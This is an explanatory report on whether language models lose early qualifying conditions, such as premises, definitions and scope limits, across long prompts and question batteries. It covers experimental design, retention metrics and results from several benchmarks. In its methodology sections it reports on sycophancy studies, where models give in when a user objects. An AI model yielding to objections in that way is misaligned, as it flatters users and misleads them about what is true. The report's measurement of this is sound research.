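# Whether language models lose early qualifying conditions in long prompts and multi-item evaluations

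## What does it mean for a model to lose a condition?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes which word is likely to follow the words so far, adds one, and repeats. People use a model by writing a prompt, and many prompts open with a condition meant to govern everything below it, such as a supposition, a restriction, a special meaning for a word, or a rule about the form of the answers. Researchers who test language models use these conditions to avoid repetition, since one line at the top can apply to dozens of questions. Testing is needed to find out whether the model still applies that line at the fortieth question. If it doesn't, its answers will still look normal, but they will answer a different question from the one the researchers intended.

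### Prompt, context window and attention

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts a token at about 3.5 English characters, and *Terminology*, from the University of Virginia's research computing service, equates 100 tokens with roughly 75 words. The prompt is the text given to the model, such as a question, a set of instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Part of it may be a system prompt, which sets rules for the entire conversation and which users of a finished product usually don't see. An opening condition can appear in the system prompt or in the rest of the prompt.

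The context window is all the text a model can draw on while producing an answer, including what it has already written of that answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it is like working memory, holds up to a million tokens in current Claude models, and keeps earlier turns of a conversation in full. It differs from parametric knowledge, which a model learns in training and which is the same for every prompt.

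Attention is the operation by which one token draws on others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it, the network design from which today's language models descend. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every token within reach, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each counted according to its weight:

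Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V are matrices of the queries, keys and values, dₖ is the length of each key vector, and softmax produces the weights. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, and the layers run one after another. In the part of the network that generates the output, each position can use information from itself and every earlier position, so information from the first token can reach the last in a single step. In earlier recurrent networks, information from an opening sentence had to pass through every word in between.

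Early text normally remains available to the model while it answers, so the model doesn't have to turn back to the instructions at the fortieth question, as a person might. But the weight the opening line receives can vary, and so can what the rest of the network does with it.

There are exceptions to "normally", and they are becoming more common. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, describe a shift among the main open models from full attention in every layer to hybrids, which combine it with kinds that need less computation. One of these is sliding-window attention, in which a token draws directly on only a stretch of recent text. In their own experiments, they set that stretch at 128 tokens, or fewer than a hundred words, following two released models, GPT-OSS and Mimo-v2.5. Information from earlier text has to come through the other layers. DeepSeek-AI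 (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, describe a model that instead merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into blocks. In some layers, each token draws on only the few blocks that score highest for it, plus a short window of recent text. In others, the blocks are much coarser, but the token can draw on all the earlier ones. An opening sentence therefore remains available in merged form, but the selective layers use it only if its block is selected.

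### What counts as a qualifying condition

A qualifying condition is a clause that a prompt states once and that changes what counts as the right answer to later material. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, define a closely related idea, the persistent constraint, which applies to every later answer until the user changes or withdraws it. "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" is a persistent constraint, whereas "Find a Spanish restaurant" is a request that one answer satisfies. Their definition also requires that a constraint be separable from the current task and possible to satisfy wherever someone tests it. The last requirement excludes cases where no answer could have followed the rule, since breaking it then would not mean the model had lost it.

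Conditions come in several kinds, and each one below changes the right answer to a later question.

| Kind | Clause at the top | Later question | Right answer with the clause | Right answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical premise | Assume the bridge is closed. | What is the shortest way to the station? | The detour | Over the bridge |
| Limit on scope | Consider only planets without moons. | Which planet is the largest? | Venus | Jupiter |
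| Stipulated definition | "Adult" means anyone aged 16 or over. | Is a 17-year-old an adult? | Yes | No, in most countries |
| Assigned role | You are counsel for the defence. | What should the jury do? | Acquit | Whatever the evidence supports |
| If-then rule | If an order exceeds £500, send it to a manager. | Where does an order for £620 go? | To a manager | Where all other orders go |
| Format rule | Answer in exactly three bullet points. | What are the pros and cons of each plan? | Three bullet points | As many points as it takes |

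These kinds of condition affect answers in different ways. A model can follow a three-bullet rule without changing how it works out the substance of its answer, but it has to take a closed bridge into account while working the answer out. An if-then rule applies only when its "if" is true, so most questions asked under it don't show whether the model still follows it. A role can be redundant because the question already implies it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* illustrates roles with a one-line system prompt that makes the model a coding assistant specialising in Python, followed by a question about sorting a list of dictionaries. The question doesn't name a programming language, but "dictionaries" is Python's term, so a model that had lost the role would probably answer in Python anyway.

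Zhu and Yuan's test conversations cover number limits, formats, roles, remembered facts and if-then rules. They don't cover hypothetical premises, limits on scope or stipulated definitions, which are the conditions an evaluation is most likely to use as framing. Zhu and Yuan's concepts apply fairly easily to these conditions, but the percentages they report may not hold for them.

### A questionnaire with one premise

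Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model judges the duties of employees. She writes a single prompt with the heading "Assume the company has already told its customers about the fault", and beneath it she puts forty yes-or-no questions. Each question is an item. The forty together, which the model answers in one response, form a battery, and an item's place in the order is its slot. The scope of the heading, meaning the part of the prompt to which it is supposed to apply, is the whole battery. Two of the items read:

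- Item 9: A manager tells an employee to delete the test records that show the fault. Should the employee do it?
- Item 31: Dana, who works in repairs, comes across the fault in an internal file. Should she urge her manager to tell the customers?

The right answer to item 9 is no, whatever the customers know. The right answer to item 31 is also no under the heading, because the company has already done what Dana would be urging, but without the heading it would be yes. Item 31 is therefore a discriminating item, meaning that its right answer depends on whether the condition holds. Only discriminating items can show that the heading no longer affects the model's answers. If thirty of the forty items resemble item 9, a model that ignored the heading throughout could still get those thirty right, and nobody could tell from its 75% score that it had ignored the heading.

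Forty items of this length come to about a thousand words, or some 1,300 tokens. That is just over a thousandth of a million-token window, so the heading is still in the window when the model reaches item 31. A layer with a 128-token sliding window, however, can directly access only about the last four items. The text between the heading and the point where the model is writing also grows as it works, because a transformer takes its own earlier output as input when it produces the next word. At item 31, the context contains the heading, the forty questions and thirty of the model's own verdicts. The researcher could avoid all this by sending each item in a fresh prompt with the heading repeated, which this report calls single-item administration, but that would take forty prompts instead of one.

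### Five failures behind the same wrong answer

Say the model answers yes to item 31. The word looks the same whatever produced it, and quite different faults could have.

A model that ignores a condition may never have applied it, in which case it has not lost it. The heading then has no effect even on the first item whose answer depends on the condition, perhaps because the premise conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge or because the model declines the role that the prompt assigns. This failure is easy to mistake for loss. *StateWise* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 240 dialogues in which constraints start and stop applying. The model followed 88.7% of the active constraints at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Distance cannot explain the 11% that it missed at the first turn, but someone who measured only the eighth turn would have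 attributed all the misses to the conversation's length. A test of one small model in dialogue is thin evidence about premises in multi-item evaluations, but the same mistake is possible there.

Sometimes the condition is no longer in the context, and the model may have had no part in removing it. Anthropic's programming interface returns an error if the input is too long, but chat applications can drop the oldest turns to make room, and a feature called compaction replaces the early part of a long conversation with a summary. A summary such as "the user wants verdicts on forty workplace cases" is accurate but omits the premise. With the questionnaire, a likelier cause is the researcher's own script, which might split the items into four prompts of ten and paste the heading into only the first. The researcher can find out whether the condition was missing by reading the text the model received.

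A condition can also be in the context window without the model being able to recall it. Recall here means only that the model can restate the condition when asked. A researcher could test this by stopping after item 31 and asking what the prompt said to assume. If the model answers wrongly or not at all, recall has failed, even though the heading that states the condition is still in the window, a thousand words earlier.

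A model applies a condition when its answer obeys the condition, whether or not the model can restate it. A model may reproduce the heading word for word and still tell Dana to speak to her manager. Zhu and Yuan call this pattern behavioural drift and found it in 88.6% of the failures in their dialogues. They also allow for the reverse, in which the model follows a rule that it cannot state. Neither ability guarantees the other, so testing whether a model can restate the premise does not show whether its verdicts depend on it.

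Finally, the model may apply the condition to the wrong items. Suppose item 36 is about a rival firm that has discovered the same fault and told no one, and the question is whether an employee there should urge her manager to inform the customers. The heading is about "the company", so the right answer is yes. A model that answers no has kept the premise but applied it too broadly, though someone who saw only the wrong answer could easily think the model had forgotten it. A model can also keep applying a condition after it has ended. In the *StateWise* test, the model went on acting on revoked constraints in 11% of the turns after the change. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a related fault in the software that stores notes for AI agents. After a temporary exception lapses or a value changes, the system still answers from the earlier and more prominent statement.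 Stored notes are a looser analogy for a heading over a questionnaire, but in both cases a condition is applied where it should not be.

### Partial loss

A condition can also lose some of its influence without losing all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher puts item 31 to a model a hundred times in each of three arrangements. With the heading directly above the item, the model answers no 95 times. With no heading, it answers no 10 times. With the heading thirty items earlier, it answers no 60 times. The condition still influences the answers from thirty items away, but less than it does at close range. A single run would produce only one yes or no, which can't show this difference. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the output, doesn't help much. Anthropic notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at zero, and without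 randomness a weakened condition either changes the answer or leaves no visible trace.

Yes-or-no scoring can also miss a premise's gradual loss of influence. Zhu and Yuan's judge marks each response as a success or a failure, which is reasonable for a rule about bullet points. But when a premise should shape a judgement, this scoring doesn't detect the loss until the judgement flips. If item 31 had asked how urgent it was for Dana to speak up, on a scale from one to five, a drift from one to three would have shown the premise fading well before any verdict changed.

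### When the model has a point

Some apparent losses are reasonable readings of an ambiguous prompt. Suppose the researcher had dropped the heading and written the premise into the first item: "1. Assume the company has already told its customers about the fault. Should the call centre expect more calls?" The researcher meant the assumption to cover the whole questionnaire, but its position suggests that it belongs to item 1. A model that answers yes for Dana, thirty items later, has read the prompt as written. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that the model does not "silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", particularly at its lower effort settings, and recommends stating how far an instruction extends. A test that left the scope unstated would penalize such a model for reading the prompt literally.

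Even the original heading has a gap. Suppose item 18 asks whether a sales assistant should mention the fault to a shopper who has never bought from the company. The heading covers only what the company told "its customers", and this shopper isn't one. "Yes" is a fair answer, arguably the better one, although a hasty scoring key might count it as a failure to apply the premise. Anthropic suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task and asking them to follow it. Several colleagues would be better for item 18, because if careful readers who can see the heading disagree on the answer, a model's "yes" is no evidence that it lost the condition.

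## How can controlled items show that a condition was lost?

Once careful readers agree on the right answers, a researcher can use the questionnaire about the faulty product as an experiment. She gives a model the same items several times, moving or removing the heading ("Assume the company has already told its customers about the fault") between runs, and compares the verdicts. She has to check for two mistakes, since the model might ignore the heading where it applies or apply it where it doesn't.

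### Choosing the items

The test depends mainly on discriminating items such as item 31, Dana's question. Under the heading, the correct answer should be "yes" for half of these items and "no" for the other half. If it were always "no", a model that answered "no" more often as a long response went on would seem to still be applying the heading.

Item 9, about deleting the test records, has the same answer with or without the heading. If a model starts getting such items wrong late in the battery, its answers are getting worse in general, possibly for reasons unrelated to the heading. These items also show when a model stretches the premise, for example by approving the deletion because the customers know about the fault. Item 36, about a rival firm that the heading doesn't cover, shows when a model has broadened "this company's customers know" to "customers know".

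*StateWise* shows why a test needs more than discriminating items. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to track and obey constraints raised its rate of following active ones by five percentage points. On dialogues held out from training, however, its rate of obeying withdrawn constraints also rose, from 13.0% to 24.6%. A test of active constraints alone would have shown only an improvement. Listing the withdrawn constraints under a "do not follow" header raised the rate of obeying them to 38.0%, so adding a note to item 36 saying that the heading doesn't apply there is risky.

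*Test, then Route* (2026) gives a template for if-then rules, with a test on the input, one action if the test is true, and another if it is false. Checking whether a model follows the rule about orders over £500 therefore requires an £80 order as well as the £620 one.

### The arms and what each comparison isolates

An arm is one version of the prompt. Five arms cover most of what the researcher needs.

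| Arm | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No condition | The items, with a neutral sentence in place of the heading |
| Beside | The heading directly above every item |
| Top | The heading once, above the first item |
| End | The heading once, below the last item |
| Top with filler | The heading once, then neutral text of a set length, then the items |

The gap between "beside" and "top" is the total loss from stating the heading only once, at the start. The gap could have several causes, because a late item has more text above it, more questions around it and more of the model's own verdicts before it. The researcher can separate these causes by putting Dana's question last and varying what precedes it.

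| Version | Between the heading and Dana's question | Order of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | One answer only |
| Filler | Neutral text as long as 39 items | One answer only |
| Reversed | 39 other items | From the last item to the first |
| In order | 39 other items | From the first item to the last |

"Alone" and "filler" differ only in distance. "Filler" and "reversed" have the same distance, but "reversed" has 39 other questions to read and answer, so comparing them isolates the effect of the number of items. "Reversed" and "in order" contain the same questions, but the model gives its verdict on Dana first in "reversed" and after 39 other verdicts in "in order". Comparing these two isolates the effect of the model's own earlier answers (and the few dozen words they add). A model that reasons in writing before it answers could work through the items in order first and spoil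 this last comparison, so the researcher should check that reasoning or switch it off.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) controls earlier answers in another way. Each simulated survey respondent answers 100 questions, each in a separate prompt. Every prompt repeats the respondent's description and includes up to three of the respondent's earlier answers. A researcher could vary the number of earlier answers while keeping the heading close to the question.

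Slot is a poor measure of distance from the heading, because the model reads all forty questions before it writes any verdict. At slot 2 it is already writing about a thousand words after the heading, and by slot 38 only another 36 short verdicts have come in between. That added distance can therefore explain little of a fall from slot 2 to slot 38. In the "end" arm, moving the heading to the end changes more than its distance from the answers. Each token draws only on earlier ones, so the model processes all forty questions before the heading arrives.

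Changing two things at once in a comparison can even reverse the apparent effect of one of them. SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to give in when a user objects), reported that models give in more when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that at the two weakest of SycEval's four strengths of objection, only the early version named an alternative answer. They added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 points. When both versions named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of five tests.

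Researchers can prevent many such slips automatically. The prompts for *MagTrace* (2026), a system that searches the physics literature, all come from one file, and an automatic test checks that their shared parts match character for character. The heading should also stay in the same type of message, whether system or user. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), moving the same block of rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points in Gemini Flash.

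Filler needs checking too, because it can give the condition away. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tests whether software agents apply a rule from their history to a request that never mentions it, and includes an audit for filler that leaks the rule and requests that hint at it. Zhu and Yuan go further and test recall in a separate branch of each conversation. Filler may also affect answers even when it reveals nothing about the condition. Gupta and colleagues added a sentence about having looked at the question again that evening. It barely changed the results in three of their four multiple-choice runs, but in the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in rose from 59.5% to 70.0%. The no-condition arm should therefore contain the same filler as the arm it is compared with.

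### Condition effect and retention

The condition effect is the extra share of condition-consistent answers that the condition produces. For a given arm and slot:

Condition effect = % consistent with the condition present − % consistent with the condition absent

Retention compares the effect of stating the condition once at the top with its effect beside the item:

Retention = condition effect at the top ÷ condition effect beside the item

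Here is an example with invented figures for discriminating items.

| | Slot 2 | Slot 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers, condition beside the item | 92% | 92% |
| Consistent answers, no condition | 20% | 20% |
| Consistent answers, condition once at the top | 90% | 56% |
| Condition effect beside the item | 72 points | 72 points |
| Condition effect at the top | 70 points | 36 points |
| Retention | 0.97 | 0.50 |

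At slot 38 the heading has half the effect it has beside the item, a retention of 0.50. Dividing 56 by 92 would overstate retention at 0.61, because 20 of those 56 points appear without any heading. A retention of 0.50 could mean that the heading fails completely in half the responses or that it has a weaker effect in all of them. The ratio is unstable when the effect beside the item is small, so a report should give both effects as well.

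The researcher needs the no-condition arm at every slot because a model's default answers can shift over the course of a battery. Suppose 40% of answers at slot 38 were consistent with the heading even when it was absent, and the other figures stayed the same. The heading's effect would then be 16 points when it is at the top and 52 when it is beside the item, so retention would be 0.31. A researcher who had measured the no-condition rate only at slot 2 would still report 0.50.

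The baseline is easy to establish for some rules. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told a coding agent to begin every function with a particular comment. The comment appeared in none of 524 functions without the instruction and in 67.7% with it, so practically the whole rate was due to the instruction. The baseline is harder to establish for premises of yes-or-no questions, because a model can give the consistent answer by chance or habit. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) addresses a similar problem in testing whether models learn invented arithmetic rules. It pairs each rule with a control that has the same range of answers but no rule to learn, and judges the rule's score against that control, "not against zero". It also avoids cases where the invented rule gives the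 ordinary sum, because a model would get those right without learning anything. Counting item 9 as a success for the heading would be the same mistake as including those cases.

Each layout also needs its own baseline. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), a study of visual judgements, repeating the question raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 2.6 points with a misleading hint and by 4.2 points without any hint, so the first gain is not evidence that repetition protects against the hint. The "beside" arm prints the heading forty times, so its baseline should print a neutral sentence forty times. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of a benchmark on social norms, uses this type of control, a definition clause that defines nothing.

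Overall accuracy can't replace the condition effect. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same sentence pairs under neutral and slanted prompts and subtracted the neutral result from the slanted one, a calculation similar to the condition effect. With a prompt that stressed contradiction, Qwen3-4B identified 97.0% of real contradictions, up from 80.7%, but its overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.4%.

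### FramingQA, a premise at the front of the question

FramingQA is the benchmark closest in form to a premise over a single item. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) builds it from 756 contexts: 294 in law, 200 in finance, 100 in medicine and 162 household tasks for a simulated robot. In one legal context, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed. The correct label is "courts", and "consumer" is a tempting wrong answer.

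The questions can favour a label at three levels. At the root level, the question names the label ("Is this a courts question?"). At the propositional level, a premise serves as grounds for the answer ("..., based on ..."). At the global level, the premise comes first and the question also names the label it favours ("Given ..., is this a courts question?"). The researchers wrote several phrasings that favoured the right label and several that favoured wrong ones. They also wrote negated versions of the yes-or-no questions. Multiple-choice questions that favoured no label provided a neutral baseline. This produced 54,756 questions. They tested nine open models from four families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on the text questions, giving each question its own prompt.

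On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 55–62% when the wording was neutral, 70–90% when it favoured the right label and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Mistral 24B and Phi-4 scored one or two points higher with wording that favoured a wrong label than with neutral wording.

Most of the loss in accuracy seems to have come from naming a wrong label, and little from the premise. Accuracy was 27.5–61.0% across models when the question named a wrong label without a premise. When a premise for that label came first, accuracy was 35.2–58.9%, and eight of the nine models did slightly better than without it. At the propositional level, accuracy was 67.4–85.2% when premises pointed to a wrong label, which was above the neutral baseline.

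Kim and colleagues also reported a strict score, which counts a context only if the model answers every version of its question correctly. Mean accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 52.4–61.0%, but strict accuracy was zero for all nine models. On multiple-choice questions, mean accuracy was 48.0–60.3% and strict accuracy was 1.4–35.2%. Strict scoring is severe when a context has 54 or more yes-or-no versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 54 versions correctly would get them all right only 6% of the time. The models' errors clustered in particular contexts, so strict scores were mostly far above what independent errors would give. When the wording favoured a wrong label, strict accuracy rose with model size within each family.

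The effect was smaller in the robot tasks, which used GPT-4.1 mini as the planner. The robot completed 56% of the task under neutral instructions, 55% under favourable framing and 52% under unfavourable framing. The gap was widest at the global level, 55% against 49%. Unfavourable framing also led to slightly more replans, about 10 per episode against 9.2.

FramingQA cannot measure how often models retain a qualifying condition, because its premises sit next to the question and should leave the answer unchanged, whereas a qualifying condition should change it. The tests also covered only open models, in English, giving direct answers without written reasoning. Still, the results suggest that an item's wording can outweigh a premise. "Should Dana urge her manager to tell the customers?" names only one course of action, which may make a yes more likely. A twin item on whether she should leave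 the matter alone would show how much of the result on Dana's item comes from its wording.

### Order, pairs and clusters

If item 31 always comes thirty-first, a failure on it could be due to its late position or its difficulty. McMillan had this problem when his agent's compliance recovered late in a session. The recovery was largely because the agent was by then writing more page and layout files, for which compliance was high throughout. In one task, compliance for another type of file fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in the next twelve and 14% after that. The agent chose its own order, but a questionnaire designer can rotate the items so that each appears equally often in every position. Rotation alone keeps the same items next to each other, so it is better to shuffle them as well.

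Every item appears in every arm, so the results can be paired by item, which keeps differences in item difficulty from affecting the comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined forty pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies to 164 programming problems that each appear under every prompt condition. It uses only the pairs whose result changes:

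χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose that 100 different discriminating items, each at slot 38 of its own prompt, match the rates from the worked example: 54 get a consistent answer in both arms, 6 in neither, 38 only with the heading beside the item (b) and 2 only with the heading at the top (c). McNemar's χ² is then (38 − 2)² / (38 + 2), or 32.4, well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. The choice between versions of the test matters when few verdicts change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the mid-p and ordinary large-sample versions to the exact conditional one, which is too cautious.

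McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, and they aren't if several verdicts come from the same response. A model that has lost the heading by item 31 will probably get the next discriminating items wrong too. Medical surveys have the same problem. In *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, patients and relatives each answered several questions, and the researchers used a version of the test that adds up the changes within each cluster first:

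χ² = [Σ (bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]² / Σ [(bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]²

For the questionnaire, cluster k is one prompt together with its counterpart in the other arm, and nₖ is the number of item pairs in it. Suppose there are ten clusters, each with ten discriminating items. In four clusters the model loses the heading and all ten verdicts change, and in the other six no verdicts change. The ordinary test counts forty changes and gives χ² = 40. The clustered test gives 4, which is barely significant, because all forty changes come from only four responses.

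Confidence intervals need the same correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) adds the covariance of scores within each cluster to the usual standard error formula. In this example, that raises the standard error of the 40-point difference from 4.9 to 15.5 points. A mixed-effects model that gives each prompt its own baseline serves a similar purpose. McMillan used one with a baseline for each run and each task. Retention is a ratio, so the simplest way to get its interval is to resample whole prompts many times and recalculate retention each time.

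### Other reasons for a wrong verdict

When a condition's scope is ambiguous, a model's interpretation of it can look like loss. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* uses a prompt to ask only whether a rule is relevant to what a character did, not whether the action was acceptable. The researcher could similarly ask human readers, and the model in a separate prompt, whether the heading is relevant to item 18, the shopper who has never bought from the company. If the model answers that it isn't, even when the heading and item are next to each other, its verdict at slot 18 reflects how it interprets the heading and isn't evidence that it lost the condition.

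Truncated output is a bigger problem in a battery than elsewhere because a length limit cuts off the last slots, where the researcher is looking for loss. In one free-form comparison by Gupta and colleagues, 21% of replies hit the limit in one arm and 38% in the other, and each cut-off reply counted as not giving in. Adjusting for this changed their estimate only slightly, from −6.1 to −6.3 points. The researcher should code missing verdicts as missing and report how many there are at each slot.

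A ceiling effect can hide the loss of a condition. If items are so easy under the heading that the model gets 99% right in both arms, the heading's influence may have weakened without changing any answer. A floor effect causes the same problem. One of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested gave in only 4.7% of the time unaided, which left little room for any arm to lower the rate. Closer cases, or answers on a scale, make changes in the model's verdicts easier to detect.

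Plain yes-or-no verdicts need no grader, but a second model that grades free-form answers can make mistakes. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 responses without seeing the grader's verdict. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.70 between the grader and the majority label, compared with 0.63 between pairs of people. If a grader makes each type of error at the same rate in every arm, both condition effects shrink by the same proportion and retention stays the same. If the error rates differ between arms, they distort retention. The rates could easily differ if the grader reads forty answers in one prompt with the heading at the top, since it might lose the heading too. The grader should therefore see each answer separately, with the heading and the scoring key beside it.

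The model gets some items wrong even with the heading beside them. These make up 8% of answers in the worked example, and they can't show loss. Dropping them is reasonable, but the choice of which items to keep affects the result. When Gupta and colleagues moved a format instruction, the rate at which one model gave in rose by 14.3 points on the 42 items it had answered correctly unaided, and by 19.0 points on the 36 of these that a second model had also got right. The researcher should use pilot runs to choose the items and measure retention in new runs. Otherwise she will keep some items that the model got right beside the heading by luck, and chance errors on those items in the "top" arm will look like loss.

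## Does an early condition weaken with distance?

If a model gets item 31 wrong, saying that the heading was too far away can mean three things. The first is that the model makes more mistakes as the prompt grows, even with the heading beside every item. The second is that a heading has less effect at the top of the prompt than beside the item or at the end. The third is that the model applies the heading until a later line contradicts it, then follows the later line. A study can support one of these claims without bearing on the other two. The main studies use facts, task descriptions, coding rules and formatting instructions, and none uses a hypothetical premise.

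### Facts and instructions in 2023

The best-known result comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues had models answer questions from a set of documents and varied the position of the relevant information. As McMillan summarises it, accuracy was highest when the information came at the start or the end and fell in between, forming a U-shaped curve. The start of the prompt was therefore one of the two best positions, although people sometimes cite the result as proof that models neglect early text. McMillan also points out that a model has to look up a fact only once to answer a question, whereas a standing rule should affect everything it writes, so the curve may not apply to rules at all.

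Dong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *BAMBOO*, tested the placement of instructions. They divided each prompt into a long text and an "instruction", which held the task description and any question about the text. The instruction came before the text, after it, or in both places. They ran four models on texts of up to 4,000 tokens and on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Multiple-choice questions about committee meetings show the effect of length most clearly (percentage correct):

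| Model | Instruction first, shorter texts | Instruction first, longer texts | Instruction last, shorter texts | Instruction last, longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 73 | 78 | 80 | 75 |
| Vicuna | 32 | 6 | 27 | 21 |
| LongChat | 37 | 14 | 33 | 34 |
| ChatGLM2 | 46 | 34 | 63 | 61 |

The three small open models did much worse on longer texts when the instruction came first, and only slightly worse or no worse when it came last. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little, but Vicuna's 6% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *BAMBOO* counts an answer in the wrong format as an error, so Vicuna was probably failing to give usable answers. Dong and colleagues describe this as forgetting the instruction. It is a more basic failure than losing a premise, since a model that has lost a premise still answers yes or no.

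Other tasks in the benchmark showed the opposite pattern. On shorter texts, GPT-3.5 correctly named the speaker of the last line in a meeting 45% of the time with the instruction first and 16% with it last. The best position depended on the task and the model, but Dong and colleagues found that putting the instruction in both places usually came close to the best result. Their comparison also moves the question along with the task description, whereas only the heading moves in the questionnaire.

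### One description over many questions

*LongIns* (Gavin, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is much closer to the questionnaire. The model plays a teacher grading a completed exam. The questions in each exam are all of one type, such as translation, classification or reading comprehension, and each already has an answer filled in. About one answer in ten is wrong, with at least one in every exam, and the model has to list the numbers of the questions answered wrongly. Exams come in seven lengths, from 256 to 16,384 tokens. At the average of 1.4 questions per 100 tokens, the shortest have three or four questions and the longest about 230.

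The main version (the "top" arm, in the questionnaire's terms) states the task description once, above the first question. A second version (the "beside" arm) repeats it before every question. Both versions end with a repeated request for the numbers of the wrong answers, so the model doesn't have to retain the grading task across 230 questions. It only has to keep applying the description, which, like a qualifying condition, sets out what counts as a right answer.

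Gavin and colleagues score each list with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed answers that really are wrong) with recall (here, the share of wrong answers that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The scores for four of the models, out of 100, were:

| Model and place of the description | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
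| GPT-4o, top | 70.9 | 59.1 | 60.6 | 55.4 | 52.9 | 43.8 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o, beside | 74.9 | 74.6 | 70.4 | 67.0 | 61.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, top | 69.6 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 59.1 | 57.5 | 50.7 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, beside | 71.6 | 67.5 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 44.9 |
| GLM-4, top | 69.2 | 64.7 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 33.5 | 23.7 | 12.0 |
| GLM-4, beside | 60.3 | 54.1 | 49.8 | 46.1 | 41.3 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
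| GPT-3.5-Turbo, top | 54.6 | 45.4 | 41.7 | 34.8 | 26.3 | 18.8 | 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, beside | 53.0 | 44.3 | 40.2 | 33.8 | 26.6 | 19.8 | 14.0 |

Every model in the table did worse on longer exams, wherever the description appeared. Between the shortest and longest exams, GPT-4-Turbo lost 29 points with the description at the top and 27 with it beside every question, so distance from the description can explain almost none of its decline. GPT-4o lost 39 points with the description at the top and 21 with it beside every question, so nearly half of its decline disappeared when the description was always close.

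Gavin and colleagues conclude that most models are sensitive to this distance, but their tables support a weaker version of that claim. In all ten models with scores for both versions at the shortest and longest lengths, the advantage of repeating the description was larger in the longest exams than in the shortest. The size of the advantage varied widely, though. At 16,384 tokens it was 34 points for DeepSeek-Chat, 23 for GPT-4o and 22 for GLM-4, but between 0.1 and 5.5 points for the other seven. Some of those seven already scored too low to drop much further. Yi-Spark, for example, scored about 1 with either version. GPT-4-Turbo, however, had the highest score of the ten with the description at the top, and it gained only 4 points from repetition.

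Some of the decline with length comes from the scoring, because F1 falls when wrong answers are rarer. A third of the answers are wrong in a three-question exam with one wrong answer, compared with about a tenth in a long exam. GPT-4-Turbo was right 95.7% of the time when grading single questions. A grader with that accuracy at every length would have an F1 of about 94 if a third of the answers were wrong and about 82 if a tenth were, so about 12 points of the drop could appear without any loss of accuracy. Comparing "top" with "beside" at the same length avoids this problem.

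In the exams with the description at the top, the GPT and Yi models caught wrong answers near the beginning more often than those further down. This could be because the description's influence weakened with distance or because the models graded less carefully as they went on. Telling the two apart would require the same breakdown for exams with a repeated description.

LongIns has three weaknesses as a test of qualifying conditions. First, it has no arm without the description, so nobody can calculate retention from it. The missing arm matters because the descriptions can be redundant. In one printed example, the description only identifies the questions as multiple-choice physics problems with answers from a to e, which is obvious from the questions themselves. Second, repeating the description shortens the distance but also reminds the model, which may read it 230 times. Finally, the results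 for a third version, which mixes question types within an exam, probably contain a copying error. Six open models have exactly the same scores there as in the main version, at every length and to two decimal places, which is very unlikely with two different sets of exams.

The evidence that long prompts hurt performance is solid for models from 2024, which are now several generations old. The evidence that distance from the instruction hurts performance is good for some of those models and weak for others.

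### Moving the instruction in newer models

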